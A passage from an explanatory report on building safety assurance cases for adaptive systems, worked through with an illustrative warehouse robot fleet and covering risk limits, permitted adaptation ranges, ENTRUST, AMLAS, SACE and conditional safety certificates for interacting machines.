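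In a second study, Sartaj and colleagues built a tool called RoboULM, in which an engineer questions a language model and improves its answers with scores, examples or categories from a standard list. Sixteen practitioners tried it, four for each system. The mobile robot group was the most positive, with a median of 4.5 out of 5 for both usefulness and ease of understanding. Across all four groups, only half of the participants gave the model's answers one of the top two ratings. One complaint was that the model produced a new answer when asked to improve the old one. The study measured opinions of the tool and did not check whether participants found more hazards with it.

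The standard list, Simula's *UncerTax*, has 11 common sources of uncertainty, including network problems, frequent software updates and mistakes by people working with the robots. Its 16 example cases include blocked sensors, position errors and unexpected human behaviour. These would help an engineer fill in the "possible cause" column of the table above. But no entry mentions fire, escape routes or the pace of work, so a team that started from this list alone could miss three of the five hazards in the illustrative case.

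### From a risk limit to a rate

The top claim limits each picker's risk of death to 1 in 100,000 per year. To compare this with the fleet's operating records, the operator has to convert it into a rate per robot-hour:

- 60 pickers × 1/100,000 = 0.0006 deaths a year
- 0.0006 deaths ÷ 1,200,000 robot-hours = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per robot-hour, or 5 in 10 billion

The target is equivalent to one death in about 1,700 years, so a year without a death is almost no evidence that the fleet meets it.

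The calculation assumes that the operator employs 60 pickers in total. If the operator employed 180 pickers to cover three shifts and kept the same limit per person, the permitted rate would triple, although the robots would be no safer. A careful claim therefore also limits the expected number of deaths at the site, here to 0.0006 a year.

Because deaths are rare, the case also needs a limit on a precursor event, which can lead to harm but usually does not. In the illustrative warehouse, the event is a robot moving faster than 0.5 metres a second within one metre of a person, and the limit is one event per 10,000 robot-hours. That allows 120 events a year, or a little over two a week, which is frequent enough to count.

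The two limits are consistent only if at most one in 200,000 of these events is fatal (1 in 10,000 divided by 5 in 10 billion). Even that ratio would leave none of the allowance for falling loads or fires. The supplier must support the ratio with evidence about speeds, weights and injuries, and revise it if the robots start to carry heavier loads.

A narrower definition, such as a robot at full speed within 20 centimetres, would be closer to actual harm, but the events would be rarer. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026), which deals with software requirements that AI may revise, describes the same trade-off, in which certifying a revision takes many more observations if the critical situations are rare. It recommends basing the definition on safety, not on the wish for more data. Its method also has designers fix some parts of a requirement so that later revisions cannot change them.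 The definition of the precursor event should be one of those parts, because if the fleet manager could redefine "close", the count could fall with no change on the warehouse floor.

### Who chooses the limit

The senior manager who is accountable for the pickers' safety should set the risk limit, within any legal criteria, after consulting the pickers or their representatives. The pickers bear the risk, and they often know things about the warehouse floor that the supplier doesn't. The supplier should not choose the limit alone, since a looser limit makes its robots easier to sell.

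The limit can be set as a fixed number, but British practice also requires risk to be reduced until it is as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that any further measure would cost grossly more than its benefit. The UK's Health and Safety Executive has treated 1 in 1,000 a year as roughly the highest tolerable risk of death for workers, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The illustrative limit lies between the two, so the operator would still have to look for reasonable improvements after meeting it.

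If the operator values preventing a death at $10 million, removing the entire permitted risk would be worth 0.0006 × $10 million = $6,000 a year, or $60,000 if "grossly more" means ten times as much. A low speed limit at the ends of aisles would probably pass this test, but a fence along every aisle would not. Including injuries changes the result. Preventing four or five serious injuries a year, at $50,000 each, would be worth over $200,000 before applying any multiplier, so slowing the pace of work may be a better use of money than another sensor.

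Another common criterion is that the machine should be no worse than people doing the same job. This suits trucks fairly well, because human drivers cover the same routes. It is harder to apply in a warehouse, where robots change the job. Burtch and colleagues found that robotic sites did better on severe injuries and worse on non-severe ones, so whether those sites meet the criterion depends on how the two kinds of injury are weighted. Comparing averages can also hide a transfer of risk, for instance from forklift drivers to pickers.

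Some researchers object to relying on a single risk figure. In *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025) follow Koopman and Widen in defining safety as satisfying a set of constraints. Sufficiently low risk is one constraint, and others can cover legal and ethical issues. This seems the better approach for an adaptive fleet, because software that minimises only average risk will raise one person's risk if doing so lowers the average. In the illustrative case, the rule about escape routes applies however low the average risk is.

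### A separate claim about service

An operator also needs a service claim, because the safest delivery robot is one that never leaves the garage, as Diemert and Weber (2022) observe in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*. For the illustrative warehouse, the service claim is that the fleet is available for at least 98% of its 6,000 scheduled hours a year, and that 95% of blockages last no more than 10 minutes. This claim should be separate from the safety claim, so that good availability can't make up for a poor safety result.

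Dropped items bring the two claims into conflict. The service claim allows 120 hours of downtime a year. If robots drop 20 items a week and the whole fleet stops for 10 minutes each time, the warehouse loses about 173 hours a year, which exceeds the limit. If the fleet manager closes only the affected aisle, and the floor has ten aisles, the loss is equivalent to about 17 hours of full downtime. But a picker in the closed aisle then depends on the fleet manager to keep every other robot out, which a full stop would not require. The operator can therefore use aisle closures only if the safety case also supports the claim that the fleet manager will keep other robots out.

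Making robots more cautious can cause blockages. Farrell and colleagues describe a common navigation method in which a virtual force pushes the robot away from each obstacle, more strongly the closer it is. When there are obstacles on several sides, the forces can cancel out and leave the robot stuck, and somebody may have to walk in and free it. An operator who responds to a near miss by making every robot keep a greater distance should therefore check whether the number of rescues goes up.

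### Writing down the permitted adaptation range

The top claim holds only while the system stays within its permitted adaptation range, so the range has to be precise enough for software to check. *User-Guided Evolution* (2026) proposes a similar device for ordinary software, an "adaptation envelope" that declares which changes an application will accept and under what conditions. The envelope determines whether a change is valid and leaves the choice among valid changes to other software. The range for the illustrative warehouse could look like this:

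| Subject | The fleet manager may, by itself | A person must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | Set 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 metres a second in an aisle, with 1.5 only if no picker is there, and always 0.5 within three metres of an aisle end | Any other limit or condition |
| Routes | Use any aisle on the approved map, with at most 12 robots in an aisle, or 4 if a picker is there | New aisles, or more robots in an aisle |
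| Pace | Bring each picker up to 240 items an hour | A higher rate |
| Faults | Withdraw a robot and reassign its tasks | Running a robot on a backup sensor |
| Charging | Choose when and at which approved charger a robot charges | New batteries, chargers or charging settings |
| Congestion model | Train a new version and test it offline | Putting any version into service |
| Loads and hardware | Nothing | Heavier loads, or different brakes or sensors |

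Several entries link one setting to another, because two settings can each be safe alone and dangerous together. Diemert and Weber's 2022 taxonomy helps to decide which column a change belongs in. It divides adaptations into four types:

- **Type 0** does not affect any safety function. Changing the order of two equally urgent tasks would normally qualify.
- **Type I** selects from options that engineers have already shown to be safe in all the operating conditions, such as a limit of 0.5 metres a second.
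- **Type II** selects from options that are safe only in certain circumstances, so the system must check them first. The limit of 1.5 metres a second is an example.
- **Type III** covers options that nobody could list in advance, such as the possible versions of a neural network that controls a safety function.

In the 2022 version, Type II changes can only add restrictions to the operating conditions. That would be awkward in a warehouse, where the conditions attached to a speed limit need to relax again when the limit falls. In their 2023 paper, Diemert and Weber allow a system to return to an earlier configuration if that configuration's conditions hold again.

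The weekly congestion model is the hardest entry to classify. A person should approve each new version unless the supplier has shown that the risk is acceptable with the maximum number of robots in every aisle at all times. The model can only choose among speeds and routes that the range already allows, but a new version could still raise the average number of robots in a picker's aisle from one to four.

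Approval also has to cover changes that the fleet manager does not make. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists recalibrated sensors, network changes, new users and newly discovered hazards among the events that can invalidate a claim about a robot. It recommends targeted tests after minor changes, and possibly re-evaluating the whole system if a change affects the robot's body, its physical authority or people's exposure to hazards. Restoring an earlier software version may not be enough after a hardware change. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a replaced gripper, which can invalidate behaviour that a software rollback will not restore.

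The same work covers who may change the safety boundary. In its warehouse example, the supplier can propose a wider range, but only the operator's safety manager can approve it, after a review of the claims it affects. The fleet manager has no write access to the system that holds the file defining the range. Site supervisors can narrow the range immediately, for example by closing an aisle or lowering a limit, but they cannot widen it to catch up on late orders.

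## Structuring the argument for a system that changes itself

Once the permitted range of adaptation is written down, the supplier can argue in two ways that the fleet stays safe while it changes. It can show before operation starts that every permitted setting is safe, so the argument never has to change. Or it can leave part of the argument open and have software complete it after each adaptation, using the information available to the system at the time.

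### Arguing once or after every change

Diemert and Weber set out what a safety case must show for each of their four types of adaptation. Types 0 and I need only a fixed case. For Type I, the case must show that the controller selects only from the listed options, that each option is safe in all the operating conditions, and that switching between options is safe. The last requirement covers periods when only some of the robots in an aisle have received a new speed limit.

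For Types II and III, the assurance case itself changes while the system is in service. A Type II case must also show that the conditions attached to the chosen option hold at that moment, and that the system copes if they stop holding. In Type III, nobody can list the options, so the case must justify the procedure the software uses to judge a new one, and the software must keep monitoring the result.

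Diemert and Weber illustrate this with a water heater that becomes hazardous if the outflow exceeds 90 °C for more than two seconds. Choosing among ten controller settings is Type I if engineers have shown that all ten are safe with any inflow. Including a more aggressive setting that is safe only with cold, fast-flowing water makes the adaptation Type II, and using a neural network that the system rewrites makes it Type III. But if an independent monitor closes a valve and cuts the power in time, all of these adaptations become Type 0, because the argument then depends on the monitor.

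A fixed argument is easier to review, but it reduces performance because every option has to be safe in the worst permitted conditions. In the illustrative warehouse, only the speed limit of 0.5 metres a second meets that requirement everywhere. At that speed a robot takes 120 seconds to cover 60 metres, compared with 40 seconds at 1.5 metres a second. An operator that wants the higher speed therefore needs some evidence from service. The supplier should still argue each claim once where it can, and leave open only those that depend on conditions on the warehouse floor.

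### The seven stages of ENTRUST

Calinescu and colleagues use a method called ENTRUST to complete an assurance case while the system is in service. The method's first five stages take place before operation, and the last two repeat after every relevant change.

1. Engineers model the controller and the system it controls. The controller model has one state machine for each phase of the adaptation loop. The system model contains unknowns, such as how often each sensor will take a measurement.
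2. A model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach, verifies the controller. It checks nine general properties, e.g. that the controller never deadlocks and that it eventually carries out every plan it makes.
3. Engineers fill in as much as they can of a reusable argument pattern and leave placeholders for the rest.
4. They assemble the controller. A tested interpreter runs the verified models directly, so nobody has to translate them into program code and then show that the translation is correct.
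5. They deploy the system, preferably in a configuration that is safe whatever happens. The underwater vehicle starts at zero speed with its sensors off.
6. In service, the controller measures the unknowns, calculates which configurations meet the requirements and switches to the best one. The results of the calculation are new evidence.
7. Software puts this evidence into the placeholders, which completes the case for the configuration now in use.

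Stage 2 provides the evidence that the underwater vehicle stops if the controller finds no valid configuration within two seconds, because this claim holds in every configuration. The claims that the vehicle takes at least 20 accurate measurements per 10 metres and uses at most 120 joules have placeholders for evidence, which stay empty until the vehicle is running.

In one scenario, the vehicle travels at 2.8 metres a second with sensors 2 and 3 switched on, each taking four measurements a second. Sensor 3 then slows to one a second. The two sensors now take about 18 measurements in the 3.6 seconds the vehicle needs to cover 10 metres, which is too few even if all of them were accurate. The controller checks 147 configurations (7 combinations of sensors at 21 speeds), discards those that break a requirement and chooses the most economical of the rest, which is sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres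 a second. The vehicle then covers 10 metres in 3.1 seconds. Sensor 1 takes five measurements a second and sensor 2 takes four, so over that distance they take about 28 measurements and use roughly 77 joules, plus the energy for switching them on. The new case cites the results of the controller's check under both claims.

ENTRUST stores every version of the case with the evidence that justified it. Auditors can reconstruct which argument applied at a given time, and a person can approve a major reconfiguration before it happens. If the vehicle stops, the record shows that no other configuration met the requirements. After a collision in a warehouse, an investigator would want the same information about the speed limit in force. But if the fleet manager changed one setting a minute in each of ten aisles, those changes would create 3.6 million versions in 6,000 hours, and the operator would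 need software to search them.

### What the evaluation measured

Calinescu and colleagues tested ENTRUST on a simulated vehicle and a prototype currency-trading service, introducing faults and recoveries into both. They also ran 30 trials for each of four vehicles with three to six sensors, varying energy use and priorities at random. The controller found a valid configuration whenever one existed and otherwise stopped the vehicle. With a fixed configuration, the vehicle would have taken only 7 to 15 accurate measurements per 10 metres during the faults.

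The model checker took less than 12 minutes to check each controller property before deployment. In service, checking all the configurations took less than 1.5 seconds for the three-sensor vehicle and less than 2 seconds for the basic trading service. The time grows exponentially with the size of the system, and the researchers consider their tools suitable for up to hundreds of configurations. The ten-aisle floor has 59,049 combinations of speed limits. Even at the three-sensor vehicle's rate of under 10 milliseconds per configuration, checking them all could take nearly ten minutes, and the pickers would have moved by then. It is better to write rules that software can check one aisle at a time.

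The evidence about the assurance cases themselves is weaker. The researchers judged them against published guidelines and found them well structured, but no regulator or independent assessor reviewed them, and the method had not yet produced a case for a system in real use.

ENTRUST assumes that the controlled system and its requirements are correct, which a separate case has to show. In several of the hazards described earlier, that assumption fails. The hazard at blind corners comes from a missing requirement, and the charging fault at Ocado's Andover warehouse was in the controlled system. ENTRUST could have produced a complete and up-to-date case despite either problem.

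The two-second deadline does not suit a warehouse either. In two seconds, an underwater survey loses at most a few metres of data, but a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second travels 3 metres, so protecting pickers can't depend on the fleet manager finishing its analysis first.

### Other ways to connect the case to the system

In ENTRUST, the controller supplies evidence for the assurance case. *AC-ROS* (Cheng, Clark and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the case to run the controller. The software reads a case drawn in GSN and uses it to set up and steer the adaptation loop of a robot built on the Robot Operating System, a common software platform. Cheng, Clark and colleagues tested it on a one-fifth-scale autonomous vehicle.

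This helps keep the argument and the software consistent, but a mistake in the case can also make the robot behave incorrectly. If someone typed 40 instead of 4 as the maximum number of robots in a picker's aisle, the fleet manager might apply that limit. An operator using this approach should control edits to the diagram as strictly as edits to safety software.

*ACCESS* (2024) takes a more limited step. In its underwater vehicle example, the claim about sensor faults depends partly on live readings, because hardware can fail at random after testing ends.

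Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, deal with changes that engineers make. Their example is a robot that patrols a nuclear store and slows down or stops when radiation passes one of two thresholds. They verify it with two sets of tools:

- RoboChart describes the robot's behaviour as state machines, and a model checker called FDR4 tests logical properties, e.g. that the right speed command follows each radiation reading.
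- PRISM, which ENTRUST also uses, calculates probabilities, e.g. that the robot enters a forbidden zone or runs its battery too low.

When an engineer saves a changed list of PRISM properties, a plugin reruns the analysis and rewrites the argument, with one sub-claim for each property and the result as its evidence. This avoids copying errors. However, for many of the properties, the analysis calculates a probability without checking it against a limit, so somebody still has to decide whether the result is good enough.

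The pipeline is only partly automated. Engineers manually link the RoboChart results to the case and add the labels meant to connect claims to monitors in service. Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design-time part of their framework. In the planned later parts, a failed monitor would reopen the affected claim, and an estimate of the cost of new evidence would help engineers decide what to redo first. For now, the pipeline would be more useful to a supplier that updates its software than to an operator whose fleet adapts every minute.

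### Learned components and autonomy

None of these methods covers how to argue that a learned model is good enough. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a process and reusable argument patterns for this. Its six stages are deciding what the system needs from the model, turning that into requirements for the model, and then justifying the data, the training, the verification and the deployment.

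For the congestion model in the warehouse, the first two stages would establish whether anyone's safety depends on its predictions and, if so, how large an error is tolerable. These answers can stay the same from week to week. The evidence about data, training, verification and deployment applies to only one version of the model, so weekly retraining would mean renewing it every week. The supplier can reduce this work by making sure the safety argument doesn't depend on the predictions. It would then need to show only that the model can't bypass the limits.

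A fleet manager could also learn by trial and error in a simulator, without a fixed set of training examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends AMLAS to this kind of learning.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* covers the autonomous system around the model. The current version (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) has eight stages, from defining the operating conditions to verifying the system. It makes two additions that matter for the warehouse.

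The first is a separate claim that the system remains safe outside its operating conditions. The supplier has to show that the system recognises the boundary of those conditions, crosses it safely in both directions and has a way to keep the risk low while outside it. A wet floor would put the warehouse robots outside their conditions, and they would need to detect it or receive a warning from someone.

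The second is an argument for confidence in the documents on which the case relies. A list of hazards, for example, needs evidence that it is complete enough, and the description of the surroundings needs the right level of detail. SACE gives the example of an office robot whose designers list "walls" without saying what they are made of, even though laser sensors may not detect translucent walls.

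SACE's top claim covers the system's whole operational life, but its activities all take place before deployment. SACE also deals with a single system and does not explicitly cover several working together. It takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, so the operator still has to choose a risk limit.

### The warehouse argument, claim by claim

The top claim for the illustrative warehouse is still that each picker's risk of being killed by a robot is at most 1 in 100,000 a year. Five claims support it. People complete four of them before operation, and software keeps the other up to date.

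*Claim 1: Each robot's own protective functions work at every speed the fleet manager can set.* These functions, which the fleet manager cannot change, are the sensor, the brakes and the circuit that stops the robot when either fails. Suppose the sensor detects a person at 3 metres, and a loaded robot reacts in 0.4 seconds and then brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. At speed *v*, the robot travels 0.4*v* + *v*²/3 metres before it stops. A picker walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second also closes part of the gap.

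| Speed limit (m/s) | Robot's stopping distance (m) | Distance the picker walks meanwhile (m) | Total (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 1.03 | 1.31 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 1.49 | 2.23 |
| 1.5 | 1.35 | 1.96 | 3.31 |

At the two lower limits, the robot stops before it meets the picker. At 1.5 metres a second, it needs more than the available 3 metres to stop, so the case must also show that no picker is in the aisle. The evidence consists of braking tests, detection trials and tests with deliberately introduced faults.

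*Claim 2: The fleet manager can apply only settings within the permitted adaptation range.* The supplier can check a model of the control loop, as in ENTRUST, and test whether the software rejects invalid commands. The operator adds evidence that the fleet manager has no write access to the file that defines the range.

*Claim 3: Every combination of settings within the range is safe enough.* This is the claim that ENTRUST assumes. The supplier should argue from the worst permitted case, which is four robots at 1.0 metre a second in an aisle with a picker, slowing to 0.5 near the blind corners. The evidence includes the hazard analysis, simulations, and data on how often a close approach leads to injury. It must also cover collisions between robots and access to the exits. The limit of 240 items an hour belongs to the separate claim about pace, which can be argued the same way. People justify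 the limit once, and software records whether the fleet stays below it.

*Claim 4: The current settings are within the range, and their conditions hold.* Software fills in placeholders in this claim while the system is running. An entry for aisle 4 might record a limit of 1.5 metres a second, no pickers according to the badge readers at both ends, nine robots out of a permitted twelve, and position data 0.3 seconds old. The check for pickers should follow a fixed rule, because a learned model that did the check would be performing a safety function.

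The claim also has to cover the change from one setting to the next. Only four robots are allowed in aisle 4 with a picker, so five have to leave before a picker can enter. A red light keeps the picker out until they have gone and the remaining robots have confirmed the lower limit. When the picker leaves, the fleet manager checks that the aisle is empty of people before it raises the limit again.

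*Claim 5: If the evidence for Claim 4 is missing or shows a violation, the robots reach a safe state in time.* A picker may walk in against the red light, or the network may fail. The badge reader should trigger a stop directly, and each robot should stop by itself if it has received no valid limit for one second. Neither response may depend on the fleet manager. The supplier can test both by cutting the network at full load. The supplier must also show that no robot stops across an escape route, which is simplest if no robot route on the approved map crosses one.

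This division determines how much of the case each change reopens.

| Change | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| The fleet manager selects another permitted speed limit | Software updates Claim 4 |
| A person approves a new congestion model | People review Claim 3, unless it already assumes the maximum number of robots in every aisle |
| The supplier updates the fleet manager | People review Claims 2 and 5 and the checks behind Claim 4 |
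| Robots start to carry heavier loads | People review Claims 1, 3 and 5 |
| The roof leaks onto the floor | The robots stop under Claim 5, and people review Claim 1 before any restart on a wet floor |

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) reach a similar solution in their argument templates for autonomous systems with learned components. One defeater they include is that changes may come too often for the change process to capture them. In response, they suggest monitoring performance continuously and defining acceptable regions for each parameter, which Claims 3 and 4 together cover.

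### Current evidence under old reasoning

An automatically updated assurance case can look more trustworthy than it is. Its evidence is recent and every placeholder is filled, but nobody may have checked for years whether the claims still support the conclusion. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) observes that assurance cases traditionally rely on people to manage change, and that adaptive AI systems may change too fast for people to maintain the case by hand. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists automatic updating of an argument's structure and the amount of operating data among the unsolved difficulties.

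The methods described above mostly refresh evidence. ENTRUST fills the same pattern after every reconfiguration. The PRISM plugin creates a sub-claim for each property on the engineer's list, so a property nobody thought of never appears in the argument.

A numerical measure of confidence has the same weakness, because it can change in service while the list of claims stays as the engineers wrote it. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) divide confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *r* successes and *s* failures, belief is *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2). In their simulated example, a detector found 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 before they add uncertainty for possible flaws in the data. In service, periods without a violation increase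 the belief, and a violation immediately turns some of it into disbelief.

In the first, small warehouse argument, every week of good braking data would have increased confidence in the claim about braking without revealing that a claim about blind corners was missing. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish defeaters that give a reason to believe a claim is false from defeaters that give a reason to doubt the support for the claim. Automatic updates can detect the first kind if someone has chosen the right measurement, but they will usually miss the second because the fault is in the step from the evidence to the conclusion.

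The objection is a good one, but it is not a reason to prefer manual updates. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite research that found manual maintenance of safety cases costly and prone to error, and an engineer can also paste a new test result under an old argument without checking that the argument still holds. A fixed pattern at least lets reviewers examine the reasoning thoroughly once, though later updates should not be counted as reviews.

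The operator should measure the higher claims directly, as well as the lower ones, to look for signs that the reasoning is wrong. If the sub-claims all hold and together support the claim above them, that claim should hold too. Suppose the warehouse robots exceed the limit of one close approach at speed per 10,000 robot-hours, while Claims 1, 2, 4 and 5 all pass their checks. Either a check is faulty or Claim 3 is wrong, and more data of the same kind will not show which. People have to look at where the close approaches happened. If most happened at the ends of aisles, the slow zone may be too short.

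Some reviews should happen even without such a sign, since a rare hazard may produce no events for years. Bloomfield and colleagues' notation includes a "side claim", which states why the claims below justify the one above, though they acknowledge that authors often omit it to save space. The case for an adaptive system should always include it, with the name of the person who last reviewed it and the date of that review. The fleet manager may renew the evidence under Claim 4 every minute, but it should not be able to update the review date.

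## Structuring the argument for a fleet of interacting agents

Claim 1 of the warehouse argument covers one robot's sensor, brakes and stopping circuit. All 200 robots can satisfy it while the fleet endangers the pickers, because some hazards arise only when machines share floor space, data or software. These hazards fall under Claim 3, that every permitted combination of settings is safe enough, and they are the main reason that claim is hard to support.

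### Hazards between machines

In a deadlock, each robot has correctly stopped for an obstacle, yet none of them can move until a person walks in to free them. Four conditions have to hold at once:

- only one robot fits in a space
- a robot keeps its space while it waits for the next
- nothing can force it to give the space up
- the waiting robots form a closed circle

Removing any one condition prevents the deadlock. For example, a robot could wait outside an aisle until its whole route through is free. It would then never wait inside the aisle, but much of the aisle would stand empty.

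Congestion can change where people walk. If robots queue across the pickers' walkway, some pickers will go round the queue through a robot lane. Even if every robot obeys its speed limit, people are now in places the hazard analysis assumed were clear. A simulation in which pickers always keep to the walkway can't reveal this, so somebody has to watch the floor at busy times.

Two controllers' adaptations can also work against each other. Suppose two suppliers' robots share aisles 4 and 5, and each supplier has its own fleet manager, five robots in aisle 4 and one in aisle 5. Each manager detects ten robots in aisle 4 and two in aisle 5, calculates that moving four would leave six in each, and moves four of its own. Aisle 4 now has two robots and aisle 5 has ten, so in the next cycle both managers move four robots back.

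If an aisle has *x* robots too many, and each of *n* controllers corrects a fraction *g* of the excess, the excess after one cycle is (1 − *ng*)*x*. It shrinks only if *ng* is between 0 and 2. Two controllers that each correct the full excess give *ng* = 2, so the traffic swings back and forth indefinitely. If each corrected half, the excess would disappear in one cycle. Testing either controller alone would not expose the problem, because full correction removes the excess in one cycle when *n* = 1.

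Shared limits are vulnerable in the same way. The permitted adaptation range allows up to four robots in an aisle with a picker. If two are already there and two fleet managers each add two, the aisle will have six.

Lost communication is another case where a safe response by one machine may be unsafe for many. A warehouse robot stops if it has received no valid speed limit for one second. When a wireless access point fails, 50 robots may stop together wherever they are, and others will queue behind them. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) has a rule that sends a drone back to base when it loses its link. This is sensible for one drone, but if 20 drones lose their link because the same mast fails, all 20 will head for the same landing area. The paper describes its rules as necessary but not sufficient for system safety.

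### Shared causes of failure

Engineers often duplicate a component to make a failure less likely. The drone framework has two navigation channels, each of which fails about once in 10,000 hours. Multiplying the two rates gives a 1 in 100 million chance per hour of losing both, a tenth of the 1 in 10 million limit.

The multiplication is valid only if the channels fail independently. Suppose 1% of failures have a cause that disables both channels, such as a bug in shared software. The rate of losing both is then at least 0.01 × 1/10,000, or 1 in a million per hour. That is 100 times the calculated rate and ten times the limit.

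A fleet has many such shared causes, including its software, map, network and batteries. Suppose an update to the warehouse robots increases their reaction time from 0.4 to 0.8 seconds. At 1.0 metre a second, the distance a robot needs when a picker is walking towards it rises from 2.23 to 3.19 metres, which is beyond the sensor's 3-metre range. If all 200 robots receive the update overnight, they will all have the fault in the morning. Releasing the update to a few robots first would limit the harm.

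Machines can also cause trouble by responding to the same message in the same way, even if none of them is faulty. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) studied how groups of people and AI agents split between roads after a shared warning. Mixed groups had lower total costs than agent-only groups. In one mixed condition, the average cost was 44 minutes for people and 80 for agents. The study recommends testing whole populations, because choices that are individually plausible can be inefficient together. A fleet manager that broadcast "aisle 4 is congested" to identical robots could send them all to aisle 5, so assigning each robot its own route is better.

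### Modules for the robots, fleet manager and site

A company that built and operated its own fleet could write a single argument for it, but most operators buy from several suppliers. Each supplier knows only its own product and may not want to disclose the design. In a modular case, each supplier writes a separate module and states what that module guarantees to the others and what it assumes about them.

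| Module | Written by | Guarantees | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot type A | Robot supplier | Detects a person at 3 metres; stops within 0.73 metres from 1.0 metre a second | Dry floor; loads of up to 500 kg |
| Fleet manager | Software supplier | At most 4 robots in an aisle with a picker; no robot waits on an escape route | It controls every robot in the hall; badge readers record everyone who enters |
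| Site | Operator | Dry floor; working badge readers; trained pickers | No robot waits on an escape route |

Reviewers can then look for assumptions that have no matching guarantee. In this table, nobody guarantees that loads stay below 500 kg, so the operator may need to weigh the shelves. The assumption that the fleet manager controls every robot would fail as soon as a second supplier brought its own fleet manager.

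Modules also limit the work after a change. Suppose the operator adds robot type B, which detects people at only 2 metres. Since a robot needs 2.23 metres at 1.0 metre a second, type B may travel at no more than 0.5 metres a second near pickers. The fleet manager's module has to allow for different limits, but nobody needs to repeat the braking tests on type A.

Matching every assumption doesn't complete the argument. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2021), in *WAP*, point out that a combination of safe components isn't necessarily safe. No row of the table rules out deadlock or two fleet managers sending traffic back and forth between aisles. The case needs a further argument about the whole fleet, with its own hazard analysis and tests, and a company responsible for it. In a farming example, Schneider and colleagues assume that manufacturers have agreed to make the supplier of the controlling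 application responsible for the whole combination.

### Certificates that robots evaluate in service

An assumption that was true at the review may be false an hour later. Schneider and Trapp developed conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, so that software can check the links between modules during operation. A ConSert has three main parts:

- Guarantees are the safety properties that a machine can offer to others, usually at several levels.
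- Demands are the guarantees that it needs from other machines.
- Runtime evidence is anything else that has to be checked in service, such as the state of a sensor or an engineer's approval of the installation.

"And" and "or" conditions connect the demands and evidence to each guarantee. Safety experts or an authorised body check the argument and issue the certificate before the machine enters service.

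*Overture*, a handbook from Fraunhofer IESE, the German research institute behind the method, explains how to derive a certificate from an assurance case. Engineers cut the case wherever the argument depends on what another system provides. The goal above the cut becomes a guarantee and the condition at the cut becomes a demand. If the argument needs all of its sub-claims, the certificate joins them with "and".

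Consider two warehouse robots, A and B, that approach a crossing from different aisles. Shelves hide each robot from the other. Robot A's certificate has three levels:

| What robot A may do | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Cross at 0.5 metres a second without stopping | A's own sensor works, and B guarantees its reported position to within 0.5 metres and is clear of the crossing |
| Stop, then cross at 0.5 metres a second | A's own sensor works, and a fixed scanner reports that the crossing is empty |
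| Wait | None |

If robot B's position sensor fails, the certificates work as follows:

1. B's software marks its position as unknown. An unknown value counts as false, so B can no longer guarantee its position, and it stops.
2. A's demand is no longer met. A loses its top level although nothing is wrong with it.
3. A stops and checks the fixed scanner. If the crossing is empty, A drives on.
4. If B has stopped in the crossing, A waits. The fleet manager withdraws B, and a person has to fetch it.

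The certificates prevent a collision, but in the last case they also cause a blockage. The operator therefore has to examine the two default responses together and count such blockages under the service claim.

In Fraunhofer IESE's approach, when engineers first connect the machines, software checks that each demand has a guarantee of the same type and a sufficient range. If B could guarantee its position only to within 0.75 metres, the check would fail. The connections also can't form a loop, because two machines could then each rely on the other's guarantee to justify its own. During operation, the software repeatedly evaluates the current readings, but the structure of the certificate stays fixed. As with ENTRUST, the updates therefore can't reveal a hazard that the certificate's authors overlooked.

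The software can take a majority vote over recent readings so that one stray value doesn't stop a robot, but this delays the detection of failures. With ten readings a second and a vote over the last three, the software may need 0.2 seconds to register a failure. A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second travels 0.3 metres in that time, and the supplier has to include this in the stopping distance.

Certificates can also pass quantities from one system to another. In Fraunhofer IESE's worked example, a laser scanner guarantees how long an area will stay free of people, and a robot arm sets its speed so that it can stop within that time. The calculation assumes people move at 1.6 metres a second, so making the scanner's zone 0.8 metres deeper than its minimum gives the arm another 0.5 seconds to stop, less any network delay.

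Trucks driving in close convoy could use the same idea. *Engineering a sustainable world by enhancing the scope of systems of systems* (2024) describes trucks that share safety information and use it to adjust their spacing. Suppose two trucks travel at 25 metres a second, and the rear one reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If the rear truck must assume that the front one can brake at 7, it needs a gap of about 23 metres. If the front truck guarantees to brake at no more than 5.5, about 11 metres is enough. A wrong guarantee would cause a crash, so the evidence for it has to be as good as the evidence for the brakes.

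Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Partner Project*, used ConSerts in a system of three search-and-rescue drones. Each drone's certificate determines whether the drone can continue, hold its position, return or land, and a decision program for the whole mission redistributes the tasks. When the researchers simulated a false-position attack on one drone, the system detected the attack, and another drone helped the affected one land without GPS.

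In another test, one drone's battery charge fell suddenly from 80% to 40%. The drone returned for a replacement when it flew without the new software, but finished the mission with it, and availability rose from 80% to 91%. But the software let the drone fly until its estimated probability of failure reached 0.9. A rescue team might accept that over empty ground, but a company that delivers parcels over streets could not. ConSerts apply whatever thresholds engineers give them, so reviewers have to check the thresholds as carefully as the logic.

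### Central and local control

The evidence that a supplier needs also depends on where the system makes its decisions. A central fleet manager counts the robots in each aisle, so the supplier can check one program to show that no more than four robots enter an aisle that has a picker in it. But the whole fleet then depends on this program, its data and the network.

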